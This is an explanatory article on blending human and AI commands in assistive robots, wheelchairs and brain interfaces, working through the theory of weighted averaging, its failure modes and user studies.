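The formula gives the best action if each party has a single best option, both pursue the same goal, their errors are unrelated, the variances are accurate, and every action between the two proposals is safe.

A single best option means the curve has one peak. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) says blending assumes that the person and the AI each "will only do one thing". The AI settles on one proposal before taking the person's command into account, so an alternative that both would have accepted never enters the average. Trautman also proved that blending is generally not optimal when either party has several good options. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the same variance formula within each possible manoeuvre, such as passing an obstacle on the left, and then chooses between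 them.

A common goal matters because the variances describe scatter around one correct action. Suppose the person wants a doorway d degrees away from the one the AI picked. With α at 0.8, the blend misses by 0.8d on average, and its mean squared error is (0.8d)² + 20. The person alone would have a mean squared error of 100, so the blend is better only when d is less than about 11 degrees. At 20 degrees, the blend's mean squared error is 276.

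Correlated errors change the best weights as well as the size of the gain. If the person's variance is 100, the AI's is 25 and their errors correlate at ρ, the weight for the person that minimises the variance is

(25 − 50ρ)/(125 − 100ρ)

The person's best weight is 0.2 when ρ is 0, about 0.06 when ρ is 0.4, and zero when ρ is 0.5. Above 0.5, the formula gives a negative weight, which a blend cannot use. In forecasting, Hong and colleagues expect people to keep adding some accuracy but to deserve little weight in typical cases, because an algorithm that learns from more of the information people use becomes both more accurate and more correlated with them. They think people can add a great deal in unusual cases if someone can tell when the algorithm is about to make a large mistake. In blended control, this is a reason to let the person's weight rise sharply when they react to something the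 AI has missed.

Accurate variances are the hardest requirement to meet in practice. If the AI reports a variance of 25 but the true variance is 150, the blend in the example is no better than the person alone. If it is 400, the blend's variance is 260.

Engineers rarely have a direct measurement of either number. Smith and colleagues estimate their robot's uncertainty from the distance between the current camera view and the tenth most similar view in its training data, and they recalibrate the estimate each time they add data. This distance can rank situations by familiarity, but it is not a variance in the units of the robot's movements. Song and colleagues note that a person's accuracy changes with fatigue and concentration. In their method, the noise of the user's interface can be measured or tuned by hand.

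Ezeh and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a practical version of Trautman's model for a simulated wheelchair. They treated joystick input as exact, gave input from a head-operated control some spread, and gave input from a switch operated by sipping and puffing a wider spread. When they applied this spread to commands to go straight, the chair turned even though the user clearly didn't want it to, so they treated those commands as exact too. They set γ by trial and error. A designer who uses the theory therefore still has to tune numbers, but each now has a meaning that an experiment could check.

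Finally, the derivation assumes that every action between the two proposals is safe. If every heading from 10 to 20 degrees is clear, the safe set is convex over that range and no choice of α will cause a collision. But if there is a post at 12 degrees, the formula still returns 12, because a bell curve that peaks at 10 has no gap at 12 to represent the post.

### Counting the same input twice

Trautman separately objected that many blended controllers count the person's input twice. They use it to predict the goal that the AI steers toward, and then average the AI's action with the same input. This treats one command as if two people had given it independently.

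Suppose, in the earlier example, that the AI's own knowledge of the room points to 10 degrees with a variance of 25, and the person steers toward 20 degrees with a variance of 100. An AI that correctly accounts for the person's input will propose 12 degrees, with a variance of 20. That proposal already uses all the information in the input, so the input's best weight in a further blend is zero. This is why Trautman says that such a system doesn't need a blending step.

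A designer who overlooks this and applies the variance formula again will give the person a weight of 20/(20 + 100) = 0.17 and get a heading of 13.3 degrees. The formula would have produced the same heading in one step if the person's variance had been 50 instead of 100. The software would calculate the result's variance as 16.7, but the true variance is 22.2.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard blended controller for a robot arm in which the person's command affects the motors in even more ways. The software compares the person's recent commands with what the AI would do for each object on a desk, and updates the probability that each object is the target. The AI's command is an average of the actions for all the objects, weighted by these probabilities. The gap between the two highest probabilities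 influences α, and the person's command is then blended with the AI's. If the person's hand slips toward the wrong object, the slip moves the arm directly and also shifts the AI's command in the same direction, so the two errors no longer cancel.

Twelve people, nine with a background in robotics, tried this controller in a study that used it as the baseline for a new method. They grasped objects faster with it than with no assistance. But their commands did not match the robot's noticeably more closely, and when audio prompts made them switch back and forth between objects, the match was worse than with no assistance. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users not knowing what the robot intended. Double counting may have contributed, since after each switch the new commands had to outweigh probabilities built up from earlier ones, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

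The objection applies to some blends more than others. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the pretrained model computes its action before the software blends in the gamepad command, so it does not use that command to guess a goal. Earlier commands still have some influence, because they moved the arm to where the camera now sees it. Their rule based on the angle between the two commands uses the person's input a second time, but only to set α. Song and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting the person's next movement from the path so far, then adding the current command once, as new evidence. This works if the errors in successive commands are unrelated, but a joystick that always drifts to the right would distort both the path and the current command.

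Trautman proved that this kind of blend is not guaranteed to use its data correctly, but did not show that double counting makes a machine perform badly. The proof does not quantify the harm, and the paper reports no experiments. In the example the harm is small, since a variance of 22.2 is still lower than the AI's original 25 and far lower than the person's 100. Ezeh and colleagues found that their blend and their version of Trautman's model reduced collisions by similar amounts, but their comparison cannot show whether double counting hurts performance, because both methods used the user's input twice. In both, the path planner's goal was a point one metre along the direction of the user's command.

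Trautman mentions that a designer could compensate by reducing the person's weight, but sees no statistically sound way to choose the reduction. The designer could base it on how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's, measured in trials where the correct action is known. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* estimates this correlation from data for people and language models that answer the same questions. For a robot, the trials would have to assign each user a target, and the measured correlation might not hold for users who choose their own.

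Blending the input in directly, as well as using it to infer the goal, preserves some of the person's control when the inference fails. The derivation treats a command only as evidence of what the person wants, but people also use commands to overrule the machine. If the software used the input only to infer a goal, a person with an unlisted goal could influence the machine only through a model that doesn't include that goal. Direct blending also offsets the AI's overconfidence. If the AI's true variance in the example were 50 instead of the reported 25, the best heading would be 13.3 degrees, the same heading that double counting produces.

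## How can two good actions average to a bad one?

An average of two good actions is itself good only if the actions between them are good too. Suppose a post stands straight ahead of a wheelchair and blocks every heading from −10 to +10 degrees, where positive numbers mean right. The person steers to +20 to pass the post on the right. The AI proposes −20, to pass it on the left. Either action alone would be safe, but the blend is

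heading = (1 − α) · 20 + α · (−20) = 20 − 40α

With equal weights, the heading is 0, which points the chair at the middle of the post. The heading is +10 at α = 0.25 and −10 at α = 0.75, so the chair hits the post for every α from 0.25 to 0.75. *Diffusion-SAFE* (Fan and Kennedy, 2025) gives the same example for a car, where averaging a left swerve with a right swerve may steer the car straight into the obstacle.

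Averaging velocities instead of angles does not help. With equal weights, the sideways parts of the two commands cancel and the forward parts remain, so the chair drives toward the post at 94% of its original speed.

The person can compensate by steering further right, but the angle they need grows quickly with the AI's weight, α. To clear the post, they must steer more than (10 + 20α)/(1 − α) degrees to the right. That is 40 degrees when α is 0.5, and when α is 0.75 it is 100 degrees, which points slightly backward.

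With α fixed at 0.5, the chair hits the post. Zhou and colleagues tested a different rule on a robot arm, which sets α from the angle between the two commands. Applied here, that rule treats headings 40 degrees apart as close agreement and sets α to 0.99. The chair then steers to −19.6 degrees and passes the post safely, but on the side the person did not choose.

### Why a gradual handover can fail

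Designers often change α gradually so that control does not jump from one party to the other. In the example, this handover from the person to the AI takes the heading through every value from +20 to −20. If α rises at a steady rate, the chair points at the post for half the handover.

Whether the chair hits the post depends on speed and distance. Suppose the chair moves at 1 metre per second, the post is 3 metres away and the handover takes 2 seconds. The chair drifts about 17 centimetres to the right in the first second and back in the next, which leaves it directly in front of the post and about 2 metres closer. At this distance the post blocks headings up to about 27 degrees on either side, so the AI's original heading of −20, which was safe when the handover began, would cause a collision. A handover lasting half a second would bring the chair only half a metre closer, and −20 would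 still clear the post.

An AI that keeps replanning may avoid the collision by turning more sharply or by switching to the person's side. The danger is greatest when the person and the AI each keep to their own side, or when the chair is too close for a new plan to help.

### The shape of the safe set

Blending fails in the wheelchair example because the safe headings form two separate ranges with the post between them. A safe set is convex if every weighted average of two safe actions is also safe, so blending them is safe whatever the value of α. If the set is not convex, some pair of safe actions has an unsafe blend for some α. Designers can check whether the safe set is convex before they choose a weighting rule.

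Many common limits produce convex sets. If two speeds are below a speed limit, so is their average. If a wall on the right blocks every heading above +10, then −20, +5 and every heading between them are safe. Combining several such limits also produces a convex set, because if two actions satisfy every limit, so does any action between them.

When an obstacle has free space on both sides, steering left or right avoids it, but the average of the two can steer into it. Choices about timing can create the same problem. A wheelchair user who sees a lift door closing can hurry through or stop outside, but going at half speed may leave the chair in the doorway.

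For a robot arm, the safe set is harder to picture, because the elbow and forearm must avoid obstacles too, not just the hand. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason that blending is prone to fail in cluttered scenes. Two safe positions for the hand, one on each side of a shelf's upright, can average to a position inside the upright.

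Whether the set of safe commands is convex also depends on how far ahead the software checks. A chair 3 metres from a post can take any heading for a twentieth of a second without touching it. A check that covers only the next command would find a convex safe set and approve the blend every cycle until the chair was too close to turn away. The software can detect the unsafe gap between passing left and passing right only by comparing whole routes.

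### Trautman's theorem

Trautman's 2015 paper contains the best-known formal argument against blending. Trautman uses the joint probability model behind the variance formula and states that blending is suboptimal in agreement, safety and efficiency if either party's probability curve has more than one peak. A curve has more than one peak when there are separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right.

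The proof writes each party's curve as a sum of bell curves, one for each option. A blend keeps only the largest bell curve from each party. The blend is the best action if each party has just one, but if there are several, the best pair of actions may include an option that the blend has discarded.

In the wheelchair example, suppose the AI slightly prefers the left and gives it a weight of 0.55, against 0.45 for the right. Each of its two bell curves has a variance of 25. The constant γ, which sets how loosely the machine is tied to the person's input, is also 25. The score of a heading r is then

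score(r) = exp(−(r − 20)²/50) · [0.55 · exp(−(r + 20)²/50) + 0.45 · exp(−(r − 20)²/50)]

The blend uses only the AI's preferred option, the left, and averages it with the person's +20. The variance formula gives α = 0.5 and a heading of 0. The full model gives that heading a score of exp(−16), or about 0.0000001, and gives +20 a score of 0.45, about four million times as high. It therefore selects +20, on the right, because the AI's slight preference for the left matters far less than agreeing with the person.

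Once a blend has discarded the right-hand option, no weight works well. Trautman points out that similar weights produce an unsafe action, a high weight for the AI overrides a safe human choice, and a high weight for the person amounts to no assistance. In the example, even a little help does harm, because with α at 0.1 the chair heads for +16, closer to the post than the person's own heading.

However, the theorem proves less than its wording suggests. "Optimal" means having the highest score in Trautman's model. If the model is wrong about where the obstacle is or what the person wants, its highest-scoring action may be worse in practice than the blend. The proof also doesn't show how large the loss is. If the AI's two options were +20 and +15, and both were safe, choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

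Several peaks do not guarantee a bad blend either. The proof shows only that the best action "in general" differs from the blend, and Trautman concedes that blending is optimal if the two parties' top choices lie close together. For example, if both prefer the left, the chair goes left for every α. Trautman adds that the theorem holds however one defines agreement, but this is too strong, because the blend would be optimal if agreement were defined to be highest at exactly the blended action.

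The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often the person and the AI choose different options. Trautman expects their top choices to match only rarely, because the person would have to pick the option the AI rates highest. Such rare agreement is most plausible when the AI chooses without considering the person's input. If the AI first uses that input to infer the person's goal, which Trautman criticises as double counting, they will disagree about goals less often. They may still disagree about routes, since both ways around the post may lead to the same doorway.

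Trautman's 2016 paper claims more than the proof shows. It says blending is sometimes "catastrophically suboptimal" and concludes that designers cannot use it for assistive driving. Its evidence for this is a set of illustrated thought experiments, which show that blending can fail badly in ordinary-looking situations, but not how often it does.

Large pretrained robot models make the problem more relevant, because many generate each plan from random noise and can propose different valid motions in the same situation. In the *Assistron* study, Song and colleagues had people use a robot arm to put a toy grape into a drawer. The arm travelled further with a weighted average than with a method that took the model's whole range of possible actions into account. They attribute this to conflicts between the model's various options and the person's commands. That explanation fits Trautman's argument,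 but they did not report how often such conflicts occurred. They reported a significant time saving over unassisted control, but not over averaging.

### When commands cancel

Blending can also fail without an obstacle, because opposite commands can cancel and leave the machine still. If a person commands a robot hand to move right at 10 centimetres per second, the AI commands it to move left at 5, and the AI's weight α is 2/3, the blended velocity is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 5 = 0. In general, the machine stops when the AI's command is −k times the person's and α is 1/(k + 1).

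By the theorem of Dragan and Srinivasa, the person can nearly always escape from such a standstill by commanding something else. The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that the machine stays still whatever the person does. For every command u from the person and the AI's response p, this would mean

(1 − α) · u + α · p = 0

Both p and α may change with u. If α were 0 for some command, the equation would reduce to u = 0, which contradicts the assumption that the person is commanding a movement. So α must be above 0 for every command, and p must equal −u · (1 − α)/α. Only the theorem's two exceptions satisfy this, an AI that exactly cancels every possible command or one that holds the machine still with full weight, as an emergency stop does.

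An AI heading for an object does not behave like this. If it commands 10 centimetres per second to the left and α is 0.5, the person can stop the hand only by commanding 10 to the right. If the person also commands 4 forward, the hand moves forward at 2 centimetres per second.

The theorem guarantees only that the machine's next position will differ from its present one. The AI may pull the machine back in the next cycle, so a hand that rocks back and forth between two points satisfies the theorem. A hand that escapes by moving into an obstacle also satisfies it, because the theorem does not cover safety. It also sets no limit on how long the escape takes.

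It also assumes that the person can give any command. Suppose someone uses a switch with four directions and a fixed speed of 10 centimetres per second, while the AI again commands 10 to the left with α at 0.5. The person can always move the hand, but not to the right, because "right" only stops it. "Forward" and "back" move it in the chosen direction at 5 and also to the left at 5, and "left" moves it left at the full 10.

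Cancellation probably affected one of the tests that Zhou and colleagues ran with a simulated robot arm. Equal blending did not reduce participants' workload compared with unassisted control. They think this was probably because one task required the person to keep moving in the opposite direction to the model. With α at 0.5, if the model commands full speed, a person commanding full speed in the opposite direction can only stop the arm. If the model commands half speed, the arm moves in the person's direction at a quarter of full speed.

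### A hand between two objects

When the person and the AI disagree about the goal, blending their commands can gradually bring a robot hand to a standstill. Suppose two cups stand 30 centimetres apart, and the person wants the right one while the AI is heading for the left one. While the hand is far away, both commands point mostly forward, and an equal blend moves it closer to both cups. As the hand approaches, the forward parts of the commands shrink and the sideways parts grow. When it reaches the line between the cups, the commands point in opposite directions and cancel, so the hand stops midway. If the gripper closes there, it grasps nothing.

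With velocity commands of equal speed, this happens only if the weights are equal. At α = 0.4, the hand still moves to the person's cup, but at a fifth of full speed. If the system averages target positions instead, its target lies between the two cups at every weight between 0 and 1. At α = 0.4, the target is 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15 = 3 centimetres to the right of the midpoint, 12 centimetres short of the person's cup.

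The AI's command can be such a compromise even before blending. Chen and colleagues' baseline controller averages over all possible targets, so if two cups are equally probable, its command points between them. This does no harm until the routes to the cups separate. After that, moving further toward the middle brings the hand closer to neither cup.

The software cannot solve the problem just by following the person whenever the person and the AI disagree. *Robot Trajectron V2*, by Song and colleagues, describes an AI that predicts one goal while the person's command suddenly points to another. The person may have changed their mind, or the command may be noise from the interface. Some systems return control to the person when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, but Song and colleagues point out that even a large disagreement may be unintentional.

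Averaging may also fail when the person and the AI agree on the object. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Robot Trajectron V3* that an object can often be held in several valid ways, depending on the task. If a person reaches for a mug from above and the AI reaches for its handle from the side, the average is a diagonal approach that may strike the rim. Many earlier systems assumed one grip per object, or allowed only grips from above or only from the side. These restrictions avoid the conflict but limit what the robot can do.

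### Actions that have no useful average

Averaging can also fail for directions and rotations because their numbers wrap around. Headings of +170 and −170 degrees both point almost straight backward and are only 20 degrees apart, but the average of the two numbers is 0, which points straight ahead. Software can avoid this by taking the midpoint of the shorter way round, which gives 180. But if one command is 0 and the other is 180, both ways round are equally short. The midpoint could then be 90 degrees to the left or to the right, and a tiny change in either command can switch the result from one to the other.

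Orientations in three dimensions have a similar problem. Robot software often stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. Reversing the signs of all four numbers gives another quaternion for the same orientation. A person and an AI can therefore pick the same orientation while their quaternions average to four zeros, which don't describe any orientation. Guler and colleagues reverse the signs of one quaternion where necessary, then use spherical linear interpolation, which rotates part of the way along the shortest arc between the two orientations.

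The method produces a valid orientation, but it may not be useful. A gripper with two identical fingers can pick up a pen equally well after a half turn, because the fingers swap places. If the person and the AI choose grips half a turn apart, an equal blend leaves the gripper 90 degrees from both, so its fingers close along the pen instead of across it. Averaging can also fail for the gripper's opening, because a command halfway between open and closed may hold an object too loosely to lift it.

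Some commands are not numbers. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that accepts only a fixed set of commands. If the person commands "up" and the AI commands "right", no single command lies between them. They average the probabilities of the commands instead. With α at 0.3, the robot has a 70% chance of going up and a 30% chance of going right.

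This kind of average is always defined, and either the person or the AI proposed each step. But a sequence of good steps can still be a bad plan. Suppose a robot needs to take two steps left or two steps right to get around an obstacle. The person's plan is "right, right" and the AI's is "left, left", and both are safe. If the software chooses between them at random at each step, with equal probability, half the time the robot will be back in front of the obstacle after two steps. Cubuktepe and colleagues deal with such cases by designing the AI's part so that the combined behaviour meets a safety requirement over the whole task.

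### Two steady controllers that become unsteady together

A blend can also make a machine unstable. So far each party has proposed a fixed action, but both usually respond to what the machine is doing. Suppose the machine has two errors to correct, such as a drone's distance from its target and its tilt. In each cycle, the new errors are a 2 × 2 matrix multiplied by the old ones. The matrix describes the machine together with whoever is controlling it:

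person alone: [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

AI alone: [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

equal blend: [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]]

If the machine responds in proportion to its commands, averaging the commands also averages the matrices. A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which certain combinations of errors are multiplied in each cycle. If they are all between −1 and 1, the errors shrink to zero in the long run. The person's matrix and the AI's both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, but the equal blend has eigenvalues of −0.5 and 1.5, so one combination of errors grows by half in every cycle.

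| Cycle | Errors, person alone | Errors, AI alone | Errors, equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 2.25 and 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.66 and 0.03 | 0.03 and 0.66 | 7.6 and 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.04 and 0.001 | 0.001 and 0.04 | 58 and 58 |

At 20 cycles a second, the errors under the equal blend grow 58-fold in half a second. When the person controls the machine alone, tilt adds to the distance error but not the reverse, so the tilt dies out and the distance error follows. When the AI controls it alone, distance adds to the tilt error instead, and both errors again die out. In the blend, each error feeds the other, so both keep growing.

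Unequal weights do not help much. The largest eigenvalue for any α is 0.5 + 2√(α(1 − α)), which exceeds 1 for every α between about 0.07 and 0.93. Giving the AI a tenth of the control therefore makes the machine unstable. As with the post, both ends of the range are safe but the middle is not. Here, the set of stable controllers is not convex, even if every individual command is safe.

The numbers in this example are deliberately extreme. The problem cannot occur in this form when there is only one error to correct, because the average of two factors between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1. It also cannot occur if each controller reduces the overall size of the errors in every cycle, because the blend's new errors are then the average of two smaller sets. The controllers in the example don't do this, since each first raises one of the errors from 1 to 2.5. People also react less regularly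 than a fixed matrix. They may notice that the machine is swinging and ease off, or they may fight it and make the swings worse.

### When one party is simply wrong

Many blends go wrong for the more ordinary reason that one of the two actions was bad. Suppose the person has not seen the post and steers straight at it, while the AI again proposes −20. The blend is −20α, which clears the post only if α is above 0.5. At lower weights, the person's mistake dilutes the AI's correct action too much.

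The user can also be right when the AI is wrong. If a wheelchair is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the user brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops in 0.75 metres. If the AI commands no braking and α is 0.5, the chair brakes half as hard and needs 1.5 metres to stop.

When a blend fails because one party is wrong, giving the other party more weight improves the result, so the designer needs a better estimate of who is right. When it fails because both parties have good but incompatible options, a better estimate does not help, because the harm comes from intermediate weights. An engineer can distinguish the two failures by replaying the situation with each party in sole control. If both succeed alone, the averaging caused the failure.

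Some arguments against blending use examples in which one of the two actions was already unsafe. In one of Trautman's 2016 examples, a driver looks up, panics and jerks the wheel while the AI is steering safely. Averaging the two commands sends the car into danger, but the driver's command would have done so alone. This is a good reason to limit the driver's influence at that moment, but it does not show two safe actions producing an unsafe one.

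An experiment by Fan and Kennedy is similarly ambiguous. They compared ways of transferring control from a driver to an AI in a simulated race car. A gradual blend kept the car safe throughout the handover in 76% of cases and led to collisions in 16%. An immediate switch to the AI kept it safe in 89% and led to collisions in 6%, although it changed the controls much more abruptly. Fan and Kennedy attribute the blend's worse results to non-convex safe sets. But the software started a handover only when it predicted that the driver would probably leave the track or hit something. The driver's action was presumably often unsafe already, and the blend kept part of it in use for longer than the switch did. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

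Dilution also matters less in some uses than in others. In the coffee-making task that Smith and colleagues simulated, a fixed α of 0.5 was slow to return control, but robots trained on those half-strength corrections later performed about as well on their own as robots trained with more responsive weighting rules.

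## Does blending help people control robot arms, wheelchairs and brain interfaces?

Blending fails when the person and the AI choose incompatible actions, and only trials with users can show how often that happens. Most trials compare an assisted machine with an unassisted one, so a good result shows that the AI was useful but not that averaging was the best way to use it. Two studies, one with a robot arm and one with a simulated wheelchair, also compared blending with another way of using the same AI.

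### A gamepad and a pretrained model

In the 2026 SAPS study, 14 able-bodied people tested Zhou and colleagues' combination of gamepad commands and a pretrained robot model. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam as a remote operator would.

Each person tried each task three times with each of four methods, without knowing which one was active. The methods were unassisted control, equal blending (α = 0.5), agreement-based blending (which uses the angle between the two commands), and takeover (in which any movement of the stick gave the person full control). In the three assisted methods, the model acted alone while the stick was at rest. Zhou and colleagues also ran the model without a person.

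| | AI alone | Person alone | Equal blending | Agreement-based blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Seconds per success, simulation | 13.3 | 23.2 | 17.8 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Seconds per success, real arm | 44.8 | 42.4 | 34.4 | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| Time the person steered, simulation | 0% | 100% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 32.2% |
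| Time the person steered, real arm | 0% | 100% | 45.4% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Workload, simulation | – | 49.0 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Workload, real arm | – | 53.8 | 38.5 | 41.2 | 36.2 |

The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores for less workload.

The model performed poorly by itself. The simulated tasks came from a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, for example by moving the objects, and pretrained models often fail after such changes. On the real arm, the model succeeded in only one of twelve trials by itself, yet it roughly doubled people's success rate. Zhou and colleagues argue that this happens because the model still has useful skills but gets into unfamiliar situations. The person steers the arm back to a familiar situation, and the model continues from there.

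Equal blending gave no such benefit in simulation. People succeeded in 44.0% of trials, the same as without help, and their workload was slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues think workload did not fall because one of the two tasks required sustained movement against the model, where equally weighted commands can cancel out. This cancellation could also explain the success rate, since each trial had a 30-second limit. For example, success rates of 80% on one task and 8% on the other would average 44%. Zhou and colleagues did not report success rates by task, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits the better results of agreement-based blending and takeover, which both give control to a person who pushes directly against the model.

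On the real arm, all three forms of assistance had significantly higher success rates than unassisted control. In simulation, only agreement-based blending did, though takeover came close to significance. The statistical tests compared each form of assistance with unassisted control, not with each other. With only 13 people, takeover's lead of 13 percentage points over equal blending on the real arm could therefore be due to chance.

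The study gives good evidence that a person and a pretrained model can do better together than either does alone, but much weaker evidence that averaging their commands helps. With every form of assistance, the model acted alone for more than half the time, which accounts for much of the saved effort. Takeover never averages two commands, yet it did about as well overall as agreement-based blending and had the study's highest success rate on the real arm, 77.4%. Equal blending had the shortest times of the three, but these cover only successful trials. In simulation, it failed more often than the other two, and its successes there may have come mostly from the easier task.

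Zhou and colleagues report that assistance reduced workload by 20.8% in simulation and 28.2% on the real arm. These figures match the averages across the three methods. In simulation, takeover and agreement-based blending each reduced workload by more than a third, but equal blending increased it by 8%.

Participants' preferences followed a similar pattern. In simulation, seven of the 14 ranked agreement-based blending first and six chose takeover. On the real arm, six of the 13 ranked takeover first, four chose equal blending, three chose agreement-based blending and none chose unassisted control.

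Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of blending may drive the arm or the object it holds into an obstacle, for example when the model steers left around it and the person wants to go right. They suggest that the person can back out by steering in the direction opposite to the model's. This works with agreement-based blending, but with equal blending it may only stop the arm. The study did not count such collisions. Trials on the real arm ended as soon as an object fell over, so some of the failed trials may have involved a collision of this kind.

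### Experts and a user with quadriplegia

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with two experts, who worked through many more tasks than the other participants could. On ten altered tasks in simulation, the model alone succeeded 15.0% of the time and an expert alone 98.8%. With assistance, the experts succeeded 92.6% to 97.4% of the time, depending on the method. Assistance did not raise their success rate, but it cut the average length of a successful trial from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13, and the experts steered for only 11% to 30% of the time.

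Equal blending (a fixed α of 0.5) did well in some of these trials. In one series, the researchers moved an object further and further from its position in the model's training data. At distances of 15 centimetres or more, the model alone succeeded in 22.9% of trials, compared with 94.4% for equal blending and 93.3% for agreement-based blending. The expert probably needed only to pull the hand sideways toward the object's new position, which an equal share of control allows.

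A person helped less when the model was already good. In a simulated kitchen, the model completed 91.3% of short tasks alone and 94.9% with agreement-based blending, during which the expert steered 14% of the time. It completed all five tasks in a row in 63% of attempts alone and 77% with blending, but with 30 attempts each, the difference is only four attempts.

Simulation probably exaggerates the time that assistance saves, because people struggle to judge depth on a screen, which slows unassisted control. When an expert operated the real arm from the same room, unassisted control succeeded in every trial of three tasks. Agreement-based blending had an average success rate of 98.3%. Equal blending averaged 93.3% because it failed in a fifth of attempts to close a drawer. Both kinds of blending were significantly faster than unassisted control at moving a marker off a plate, but not at closing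 the drawer or opening a cabinet.

The study's only disabled participant was a 40-year-old man who had lived with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) for 20 years. He used the system at home, operating large joysticks and buttons with his remaining shoulder movement. In simulation, assistance raised his success rate by 8.3% and cut his completion times by 16.9%. On the real arm, it cut his completion times by 15.5% but did not change his success rate.

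He nevertheless preferred unassisted control in both settings. In simulation, his workload score was 39.2 without help, 25.0 with takeover, 28.3 with agreement-based blending and 68.3 with equal blending. On the real arm, it was 27.5 without help and higher with every form of assistance, from 36.7 with takeover to 44.2 with equal blending.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that his unusual skill explains this. He had extensive experience with robot arms, and controlling the real arm without assistance took him about half as much effort as it took the average able-bodied participant. He also had no training with the assisted methods and did not know which one was active. Hiding the method protects a comparison from bias, but it makes the machine harder to predict than it would be in everyday use. One person's case cannot show what most disabled users would prefer, but it does show that able-bodied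 beginners are a poor guide to an experienced disabled user, even when assistance improves the performance of both.

### A simulated wheelchair

In 2017, Ezeh and colleagues, including Trautman, directly tested Trautman's objection to blending. They compared a standard blend with probabilistic shared control, a practical version of Trautman's model that scores the person's and the AI's options together. Participants sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a virtual one along a corridor with several tight sections, through an open space and through a narrow doorway.

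They used three interfaces. The joystick allowed fine control. The head-array, a set of three switches operated with the head, and the sip-puff switch could each indicate only eight directions. Every participant drove once with each combination of interface and assistance, for about five minutes, after up to ten minutes of practice.

| Average collisions per drive | No assistance | Blending | Probabilistic shared control |
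|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head-array | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods significantly reduced collisions when participants drove with the sip-puff switch or the head-array. Neither significantly improved driving with the joystick, probably because able-bodied participants already found it adequate.

In theory, probabilistic shared control should be safer than blending, and with the sip-puff switch it had fewer collisions on average. But the number of collisions with blending varied greatly between participants, with a mean of 9.4 and a standard deviation of 14.1. Since nobody can have fewer than zero collisions, a few people must have had many more than the others. With this much variation among ten participants, a difference of four collisions could easily be due to chance, and Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods' overall performance as similar.

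With the head-array, blending did slightly better. It had fewer collisions, and it was the only method that significantly shortened the route, from 71.9 metres to 65.3. Participants also rated it higher for satisfaction and for how quickly they became skilful. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that blending was easier to learn because it restricted movement less. With the sip-puff switch, participants rated probabilistic shared control as significantly more useful than no assistance, and rated blending in between. Workload did not differ significantly between methods with any interface.

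Probabilistic shared control always executes one of the planner's actions, so it is only as safe as the planner. The planner's map divided the course into squares about as wide as the smallest gap the chair needed in tight places, so the planner sometimes misjudged whether the chair would fit. Ezeh and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to this error, which a better way of combining actions could not correct.

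Blending may have done well because its weighting rule gave the planner more control as the chair approached an obstacle. In the earlier example of a post, α was dangerous between 0.25 and 0.75. If full clearance means 3 metres and the constant in the rule is 5, α is in that range when the chair is between 83 and 17 centimetres from the obstacle, and above 0.75 at closer range. The participants drove slowly, covering about 70 metres in five minutes, or 0.23 metres per second. At that speed, a chair that brakes at half a metre per second squared stops in about 5 centimetres. The planner would therefore have most of the control while there was still room to stop, even if averaging had pointed the chair at the obstacle earlier. A faster chair, or a car, might not have room to stop.

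This explanation is an inference, because Ezeh and colleagues did not report α during the drives. The rule used clearance along the planner's route, so α may sometimes have stayed low near a wall.

The course and the planner may also have made conflicts rare. Walls on both sides of a corridor usually leave a single range of safe headings, so the average of two safe headings is also safe. The planner also took its goal from the user's steering, which made it likely to choose the user's side of an obstacle. The experiment therefore shows that blending can work well on such a course, but it was not a demanding test of Trautman's argument, which concerns situations with several separate good options.

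The choice of participants also affects the results. Ezeh and colleagues recruited 13 able-bodied people aged 23 to 30 but analysed only the ten who finished with the sip-puff switch, so the averages leave out the people who had the most trouble with it. But people who drive with such a switch every day would probably have far fewer than 29 collisions without help, so assistance would have less to improve.

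### Blending with brain implants

Brain-computer interfaces are well suited to blending because their signals are so unreliable. Farhadi and colleagues describe brain and muscle signals as noisy, limited in the information they carry, and variable both between people and within one person. By the variance formula, the AI should get a high weight when the input is this noisy, and blending has much room to improve control.

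In the best-documented early trial, two people with quadriplegia controlled a robot arm through electrodes in their brains. The team first described the system in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* in 2015 and published an extended journal version in 2017. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) reported the most detailed results in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*.

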